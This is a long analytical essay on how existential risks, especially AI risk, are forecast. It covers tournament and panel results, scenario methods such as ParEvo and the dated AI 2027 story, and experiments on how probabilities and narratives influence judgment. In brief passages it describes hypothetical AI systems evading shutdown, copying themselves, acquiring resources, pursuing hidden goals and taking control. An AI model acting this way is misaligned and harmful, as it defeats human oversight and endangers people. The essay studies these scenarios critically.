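Few participants changed their forecasts, despite four months of discussion and the prospect of payment. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when the outcome will never embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried others were.

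The format may have contributed too. Participants described slow written exchanges between anonymous users, spread over 59 questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the remaining participants made little effort, and a few reportedly rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend months forecasting it. The background material on AI may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

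Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern seems to reflect a difference in how fragile people think the world is, since a purely technical disagreement about AI would not produce it.

### The spread behind the medians

The individual answers differ far more than the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of superforecasters put the chance below one in five million, which is too low to justify the $100 billion prevention programme, although the group's median is high enough. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave figures between one in 1,000 and near certainty, and their answers for extinction by 2030 varied by a factor of about ten billion.

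The published confidence intervals are narrow, which can easily mislead readers. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. But the interval measures how precisely the sample determines the group's median, not how uncertain the forecasters were or how far the median might be from the truth. Recruiting more people of the same kind would narrow the interval even if they all shared the same mistake.

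### How accurate the forecasts have been

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. That September FRI published a study of the forecasts' accuracy, which it summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields scored almost equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extends the trend.

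The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that duly failed to happen. They would have done badly on AI, where progress was faster than nearly everyone expected. Participants had given these probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
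| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but their expectation of rapid change made them less accurate on climate technology. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. Errors in opposite directions help to explain how the two groups could have similar overall scores despite such different forecasts.

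Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

These misses are a reason to raise the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. In a follow-up question, they raised their median from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI with very broad abilities would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the AI experts' figure, so assuming faster progress closes only part of the gap.

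### What the missing correlation means

FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates deserved more trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore barely change the overall estimates.

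Tournament forecasters with good scores have so far tended to give neither higher nor lower probabilities of extinction than the others. This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' record makes 0.38% more credible than 3%, and it equally weakens the argument that the experts' better performance on AI supports 3%. Before this evidence from actual forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued mathematically that scores could not reveal that someone overestimates rare dangers.

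The result does not prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, since it rests on only thirty-eight questions and a select group of participants. The average accuracy of the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real but modest relationship. Still, anyone who cites a track record as a reason to believe an estimate for 2100 has to show that the two are connected, and the largest relevant dataset shows no connection.

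Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This fits the finding that the most worried participants overestimated others' concern. It would be evidence about the risks themselves only if people who understand others' opinions well also tend to be right about unprecedented events.

### Newer panels and surveys

In November 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will survey the same people repeatedly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, whose answers FRI compares with those of superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, FRI asked about AI directly causing a catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament. It reports the experts' medians in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic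 Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Asking about the scenarios separately helps to distinguish people who think AI will advance slowly from those who expect it to advance quickly but safely, a difference that a single unconditional number hides.

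The LEAP experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 10%, half the figure that the tournament's experts gave in 2022. The two projects recruited different people, and the earlier group included specialists in pandemics and nuclear war, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

LEAP's repeated questions are better evidence of changing opinion. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, narrowing the gap between the groups. Nine months of news about AI may have caused this narrowing, which four months of debate had failed to produce, though the question was about AI's importance rather than its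 danger.

Superforecasters are now more worried than experts on at least one question. They give a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. FRI can check forecasts of this kind much sooner than forecasts of extinction.

Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher estimates. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents saw a 20% chance that within five years AI would do something "catastrophic" that harms humanity or causes a million deaths. This does not contradict LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, because LEAP's threshold of killing 10% of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths. The article's headline makes a different claim, that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous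 capabilities.

Some surveys measure what people want done rather than what they expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This result is directly relevant to policy, but it does not show how large a risk the respondents had in mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want a pause, and so might someone who puts it at 50%.

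FRI also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. That July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on FRI's test of forecasting ability. But the test measures accuracy on questions that are soon resolved, and the tournament gives no reason to think that such accuracy carries over to forecasts of catastrophe. The models have also presumably learned from published human estimates, so their forecasts are not an independent check on those estimates.

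### How the wording of a question changes the answer

FRI asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Their median was below one in 10 million, roughly a million times lower.

The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Percentages may lead people to choose numbers between 1 and 99, odds may remind them of lotteries, and examples of tiny probabilities could lower their answers. Either way, many respondents seem to have had no definite number in mind and wanted only to convey that extinction was possible but unlikely.

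Experts and superforecasters may be less susceptible, since many had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One FRI employee expected this, but the tournament did not test it. Even a much smaller effect could change a decision. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates only a hundredfold, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 0.004%, well below the break-even threshold of 0.03%. Karger accepts that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities reliably. FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding better methods among its priorities.

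People can also misunderstand what a forecasting question means. In one question, LEAP asked participants to predict what share of the panel would later agree that a given scenario best described AI progress. FRI first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after a reader objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). The predicted share can differ greatly from the probability. Someone who is 60% sure of slow progress, and who expects the panel to agree once the outcome is known, might reasonably predict that nearly everyone will choose the slow scenario.

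### Finding out where people disagree

Karger argues that the tournament is useful even if both groups of forecasters are wrong, because people who debate policy already rely on unstated forecasts and the published ones give them a point of comparison. He likens the tournament to the regular surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect, because economists soon learn what inflation was and can correct their methods.

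A follow-up project is stronger evidence for his view. FRI brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

The researchers also looked for short-term events that would bring the two sides together. The best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap of roughly 25 by 2030. A question that would greatly change the sceptics' minds shows why. It asked whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent,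 their estimate if it did not happen, x, must satisfy

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

which gives x ≈ 0.09%. They therefore expected, with 99% confidence, to learn almost nothing from the answer.

The project also found that the two sides agreed more than the headline figures suggested. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of mental work. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Such outcomes included extinction and some disasters in which at least half of humanity dies. Much of the two groups' disagreement was about when the danger would arrive. This matters for policy, because people who expect the danger later may still support long-term safety research while opposing emergency restrictions. Essays might have revealed the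 same thing, but asking both sides for probabilities over two periods made it clear.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find forecasting questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which future events would most change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions. This method uses forecasters' reasons to decide which probabilities are worth collecting.

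Written reasons also matter to officials. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in their proposal that "stand-alone, numerical probabilities win few hearts and minds". Karger cites research on US intelligence agencies, which made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because decision-makers wanted explanations. Recording the reasons behind forecasts could make a tournament more useful to officials, but it does not make the median forecasts accurate enough for a cost-benefit calculation.

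### What the 2030 results could settle

The tournament's next large group of questions, which resolves in 2030, covers global temperatures, clean energy, disease outbreaks, the use of nuclear weapons and the economic effects of AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. FRI will be able to see whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether the best medium-term forecasters differ from the others in their views on extinction.

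Precise wording makes answers easier to score but may exclude important events. For example, LEAP asked whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

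The 2030 results will reveal almost nothing directly about who is right on extinction. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. Suppose someone considers these two figures equally likely to be correct. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the superforecasters' figure is correct as

0.999999 / (0.999999 + 0.9998) ≈ 50.005%.

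Even reaching 2100 without extinction would provide little evidence about which forecast is more accurate. Applying the same calculation to the 3% and 0.38% forecasts for 2100 raises the probability that the lower one is right from 50% to only 50.7%.

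## Scenario exercises and written futures as research

Someone who writes a scenario has to decide who does what, in what order, and why nobody stops them, whereas a forecaster can put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% without explaining how it would happen. These details make gaps in the reasoning easier to find, and if they include dates, readers can later compare the scenario with events. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11%.

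Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways. Some collect many stories so that nobody has to rely on one. Climate scientists have written small sets of stories and required each to be physically possible. One group of AI forecasters wrote a single, highly detailed story and has been revising its forecasts since.

### Collecting many futures with ParEvo

The evaluation consultant Rick Davies developed the web application ParEvo in 2019. Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *ParEvo*. An organiser writes an opening paragraph, and each participant, working alone and anonymously, adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everyone then reads all the additions and continues one of them, and the process repeats. Some paragraphs get several continuations, so the story branches, while others get none and end there. Finally, participants pick the surviving storylines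 they find most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

Scenario exercises aim to prepare people for a range of futures rather than predict one. Davies argues in *Evaluating the Future* (2020) that planners should consider several futures because a model needs enough variety to match the world they want to influence, a principle from the control theorist Ross Ashby. They also suit Currie's case for searching far from familiar ideas.

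In spring 2022, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge used ParEvo to explore the future of its own field. Ten participants, mostly early-career researchers, wrote 77 paragraphs over eight rounds. Nine storylines survived and 25 died out. All nine descended from just two first-round paragraphs, and halfway through the organiser worried that the surviving storylines would all descend from only one.

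*Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) groups the results under three themes: conflict and reconciliation within the field, who brings about change, and how the stories turn out. The stories differ in whether civil society or governments drive events, and in whether the field's influence is worldwide or only local. Participants also distinguished futures in which researchers split into camps from futures in which they combined their approaches.

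Participants' ratings contradicted each other outright in four cases, three of them about likelihood. In those three, one participant chose a story as the most likely of the nine and another chose it as the least likely. The participants had written the stories together and met every day during the exercise. They had little time to discuss the ratings afterwards, so nobody knows whether they could have resolved the differences.

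This disagreement matters because Davies and colleagues use the ratings to advise planners on how to respond. They suggest trying to prevent an undesirable future if it is likely, but only watching for changes if it is unlikely. Planners cannot follow this advice when participants put the same story at both ends of the scale.

A storyline's survival in the exercise should not be taken as a judgment of its likelihood, since participants were free to continue whichever paragraph interested them. Survival was most closely linked to whether individual researchers brought about change in the storyline, which may be better evidence of what interests young researchers than of what the future holds. Bostrom's good-story bias could easily affect a method in which participants can abandon dull storylines.

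The exercise was more useful for what it revealed about the participants' own field. Beard and colleagues conclude that the community needs ways to resolve its conflicts and should plan for how its research might affect the risks. They also call for more reflection on what the community wants to achieve and how it would know whether it was progressing. People who have not settled those questions will struggle to agree on whether to produce estimates or stories. Ten participants cannot represent the whole field, but the lesson is consistent with the disagreements among its better-known members.

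It is harder to find out whether such exercises change decisions. *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) notes that organisers do not have to report what happened afterwards. Some organisers had hoped to influence a strategic plan or revise a protocol for managing risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says that many participants wanted more time to evaluate the storylines, and warns that the work can be stressful and time-consuming.

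### Climate storylines

In a 2018 paper, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed that scientists describe climate risks through "storylines", which are physically consistent accounts of past events or of events that could plausibly happen. This makes storylines more constrained than ParEvo exercises, in which participants can write almost anything. Scientists using storylines do not assign them probabilities in advance, but concentrate on what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

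The method responds to a particular difficulty. Scientists understand the direct effects of heat well. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. They are much less sure how winds and storm tracks will shift, and this often determines whether a region gets wetter or drier. For a flood that occurs under a given wind pattern,

P(flood and pattern) = P(flood | pattern) × P(pattern).

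Scientists often know a good deal about the first term on the right but very little about the second. In a storyline, they assume the pattern and work out what follows, so uncertainty about the winds does not undermine the rest of the analysis.

Averages can also mislead planners. Suppose half the climate models predict that a region's winters will become 20% wetter, and the other half predict 20% drier. The average is no change, which none of the models predict. A water company that tests its reservoirs against both a wet storyline and a dry one will be better prepared than one that plans for the average.

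Shepherd and colleagues also wanted planners to be able to start from a weakness, such as a flood barrier of a certain height, and work backwards to the weather that would overwhelm it. They thought people respond more readily to events than to probabilities, and that exploring the limits of what is plausible helps prevent surprises. Other scientists can check the physics in a climate storyline, which makes it more credible than a ParEvo story about politics. But if the water company can afford higher flood defences or a larger reservoir, but not both, it still has to judge which storyline is more likely, or which failure would be worse.

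### How much attention extreme warming deserves

In 2022 Luke Kemp, co-author of *Democratising Risk*, and colleagues published "Climate Endgame", which called for more research on the worst outcomes of climate change. They asked whether warming could cause mass extinctions, how it might kill or sicken very large numbers of people, and how it could set off wars, political breakdown or financial crises. They also wanted researchers to combine the evidence in an "integrated catastrophe assessment", and proposed that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prepare a special report on the subject.

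Part of their case was that the panel's reports devote too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, given how likely it is. This argument for studying extreme scenarios relied on a probability, because a lack of research on such warming would be sensible if it were almost impossible.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They pointed out that climate studies already rely heavily on a very-high-emissions scenario that the three critics consider implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

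Both sides could be right about the existing research. A study can assume extremely high emissions but cover only crop yields or sea level, and not whether governments would survive the resulting famine or migration. Moderate emissions could also cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect. More papers using the same high-emissions scenario would therefore not answer Kemp's questions.

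The disagreement does show how a scenario's status can change as people use it. Researchers designed the high-emissions pathway to explore a wide range of outcomes and did not assign it a probability, but many later papers and news reports presented it as the future to expect if governments did nothing.

### A dated story about superhuman AI

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues took a bigger risk by describing one detailed future with dates. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group stated that its goal was "predictive accuracy".

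In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, nearly automates computer programming in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. AI systems then speed up AI research, and by the end of the year they surpass the best people at every mental task. Staff find signs that the systems are pursuing goals of their own. An employee leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down, adopts a safer design and keeps control of its AI.

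The story was only partly based on the forecasts published with it. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains the relationship in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. The team prepared its forecasts of computing power early and built them into the text. The forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone mostly came later, and changing the story's dates to fit them would have taken a lot of work. Those later forecasts influenced the spacing of some events, but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. An error in the timing model therefore does not refute the story, but the model also provides little support for the story's dates.

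Writing the scenario also required deciding what a "most likely" story is. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for the next month will never include such an event, but the chance of five years passing without one is only 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. The resulting story would be unrealistically calm. The scenario therefore includes some improbable details, and Lifland thinks it should perhaps have included more.

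One of the most useful results came when the authors tried and failed to write a hopeful ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe. They could not come up with international politics that seemed realistic, and the version they published has only a few months' delay and relies on luck. This is evidence about their beliefs, not about the world, but it identifies an obstacle that a single probability of success would not have shown. It also gives critics something definite to dispute, such as whether the United States and China could agree on a longer pause.

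### Readers and critics

The scenario attracted far more attention than its authors expected. Its best-documented reader in government is the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. In the same interview, Vance questioned whether the United States could pause AI development if China did not. In the scenario, the company keeps racing largely because of fear of China. The interview is evidence that the scenario reached a senior official, but not that it changed policy.

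Lifland told AXRP that many readers focused on the year in the title of AI 2027. He and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but each thought it would probably take longer. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to correct the misunderstanding. Lifland was also disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the team had offered prizes for them.

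The most serious criticism concerned the timing model. A blogger who writes as titotal examined its use of "time horizons", which measure how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, any number of further doublings will be complete within

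T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months and would move AI from ten-minute tasks to tasks that take a person a month of working hours. If AI had started a thousand times worse, it would need 20 doublings, but those would take only about 44 months. With a constant doubling time, the worse start would add 50 months instead of 11. The forecast thus depends far more on the assumption about acceleration than on the measurements of what AI can do.

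Peter Johnson had reported other problems with the model earlier. Lifland accepts that titotal made some good points, and the team changed the model in response, but he rejects titotal's arguments against the value of such work. The team also admitted an error in a graph it had shared. In a later update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, though the group chose many inputs by judgment and acknowledges that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

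### How the dates and predictions have fared

When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AI as capable as top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028. By early 2026 it had moved to about 2030. The forecasts then became earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original project, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. It says the scenario's authors drifted towards its position during 2025 and then "snapped back".

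In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors compared their first predictions with events, and they extended the comparison to mid-2026 in their later update. The results include:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
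| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best Chinese and American models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China brings its AI projects together, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

Overall, the authors judged that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop those from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. By the summer of 2026, they put the pace at 70–90%.

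In November 2026 they changed their minds again. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that, unless people deliberately slow down, there will probably be an AI researcher in 2027 so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers.

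That conclusion relies heavily on one company and one measure, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. It was also published quickly, with a warning about possible errors. Still, the scenario has been a good guide to the growth of AI's technical abilities, at a time when most forecasters expected slower progress. It has been less reliable about politics and competition between companies.

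*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, written by someone with no connection to the project, also checks the predictions and publishes evidence for and against each one. But it uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one of its reference points, so its assessment is not fully independent of the project's.

So far, only the opening of the story can be checked against events. A correct forecast of a company's revenue does little to support the story's later account of AI taking control of the world and killing people. Lifland puts the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill everyone below 50%, even though the ending the authors considered more likely comes close to that outcome.

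Kokotajlo uses the scenario as a schedule to measure progress against. If events run at 75% of the scenario's pace, for instance, full automation of coding arrives in mid-2027. This gives the scenario a scientific use that most lack, because its authors can measure how wrong they were and adjust their expectations.

### Choosing scenarios without probabilities

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026 by the policy research organisation RAND, advises government officials to treat such forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed the work and checked the claims and citations. The report is useful mainly for its synthesis of other people's work and for its advice.

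Sarma and colleagues argue that officials learn little about what to do from a 20% chance of some event, because the number does not show whether a given action would change that chance. This is a sound objection to a number on its own. A measure that lowered the risk from 20% to 10% might be worth a great deal, while one that lowered it to 19.9% might not be worth its cost. But to tell these cases apart, officials also need an estimate of the chance of the event if they act. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, so their objection is a reason to produce more estimates, and more useful ones.

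They also suggest that planners stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is poor. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. This advice is reasonable, but deciding whether a scenario is plausible still requires judging how likely it is. An alien invasion would be consequential and demanding, and no government is ready for one, so planners can leave it out only because it is improbable.

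Planners face the problem again when they cannot afford to prepare for everything on the list. Suppose plans A and B cost the same. Let p be the probability of the scenario that each plan addresses, and H the harm that the plan would prevent if the scenario occurred. Plan A is the better choice if

p(A) × H(A) > p(B) × H(B).

If A would prevent ten times as much harm as B, officials should choose A unless B's scenario is more than ten times as likely as A's. They need a rough idea of the ratio between the two probabilities, which they can have without knowing either one.

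Officials can avoid even that comparison when one measure helps in every scenario they are considering. Sarma and colleagues recommend expertise within government, the capacity to test AI systems and ways of tracking their progress, all of which would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. The date matters for other policies. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if officials think powerful AI may arrive soon, and money spent on a remote possibility cannot be spent on present needs. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how much time they thought they had.

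They also warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable. Written scenarios can make officials consider a future they would prefer to ignore. Officials could then overcorrect, since experiments suggest that people judge an event more likely after reading a vivid account of it. Planners who choose scenarios without discussing likelihood would still be influenced by their impressions of how likely each one is.

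## Experiments on how readers and officials respond to numbers and stories

### Detailed stories and imagined events

The best-known evidence that a detailed story can distort judgments of probability comes from a July 1982 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

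These averages contradict each other. Let S be a suspension of relations and I an invasion of Poland. A suspension either comes with an invasion or comes without one, so

P(S) = P(S and I) + P(S and not I).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(S) must be at least as large as P(S and I). Tversky and Kahneman published the results in 1983 and named the error the conjunction fallacy.

In Istanbul each analyst saw only one version of the question, but other people made the same mistake when they saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most students (85%) chose the second option. Critics reply that many students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist,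 which would make their answer reasonable. That reading cannot explain the Istanbul result, because the analysts who judged the suspension alone had no other option to contrast it with.

The higher estimate may be the more accurate one. An analyst who thought only about diplomatic relations may have overlooked Poland, and the longer question supplied a plausible cause. A reader who becomes more worried about AI after finishing a scenario like *AI 2027* may likewise have learned of a route to disaster they had missed, or may simply have found the details convincing. We can't tell which from the change in their estimate alone.

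Imagining an event can also raise its judged probability. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then rated the candidate they had imagined as more likely to win. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told about 120 students that a disease was spreading on campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely.

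This second result supports Bostrom's warning that a dull danger can seem far-fetched. The gradual loss of topsoil may be harder to picture than a city in ruins, which could lower people's estimate of the risk from topsoil loss even if the evidence for it is good.

Scenario planners face a related problem, which the political psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, experts judged the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada, exactly one of which had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had worked through more detailed scenarios, the total rose well above one. In a hypothetical case, someone gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up, then considers three separate ways it might break up and gives them 15%, 10% and 10%. The chance of a breakup is now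 35%, and the total is 115%.

The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas, inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes had better forecasting records in his research, so a good record does not prevent this error. The same error can affect estimates of extinction risk built from a list of scenarios. An assessor can catch part of it by also estimating the probability of futures in which humanity survives and checking that all the probabilities add up to one, but someone reading a single frightening scenario cannot make this check.

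### Numbers and words in national security decisions

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs a "fair" chance of success. Brigadier General David Gray, who had worked on the assessment, meant odds of about three to one against. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman 2018) quotes an account that says Gray regretted, sixteen years later, not having insisted on figures.

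Many intelligence agencies still prefer to express likelihood in words rather than numbers. Under a 2015 memorandum, analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency may not use percentages to do so. Defenders of this practice fear that numbers make guesswork look scientific and lead officials to act too readily, and Cremer and Kemp have a similar worry about estimates of existential risk. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. Most of the officials were US military officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the naval equivalent.

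In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces. They used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information. Some read the probabilities as words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages, such as 65%. One group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read percentages, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

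The other results are weaker. Among 208 officials who considered all three proposals, numbers reduced support by only 0.10 points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, the reduction was 0.45 points. Numbers did not consistently increase support for acting in any scenario, so the fear that they encourage recklessness looks mistaken, at least for decisions of this kind.

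It is less clear that numbers themselves made people more cautious, because the words and percentages may not have meant the same thing to readers. The hostage scenario described harm to civilians as either "unlikely" or 35% likely. Earlier research that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so officials who read the word may have thought the mission safer than those who read the percentage did. Percentages also let readers combine the chances of separate steps, which they can't do with "likely" and "very likely". If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are at the site and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the mission has a 52% chance of success.

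The result could also be a problem for people who want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophe. A prevention programme is a proposed action too, so numbers might make officials more hesitant to approve it. But officials might equally see doing nothing as the risky choice. The experiment concerned a hostage rescue, so it doesn't show which choice they would favour when the danger comes from waiting.

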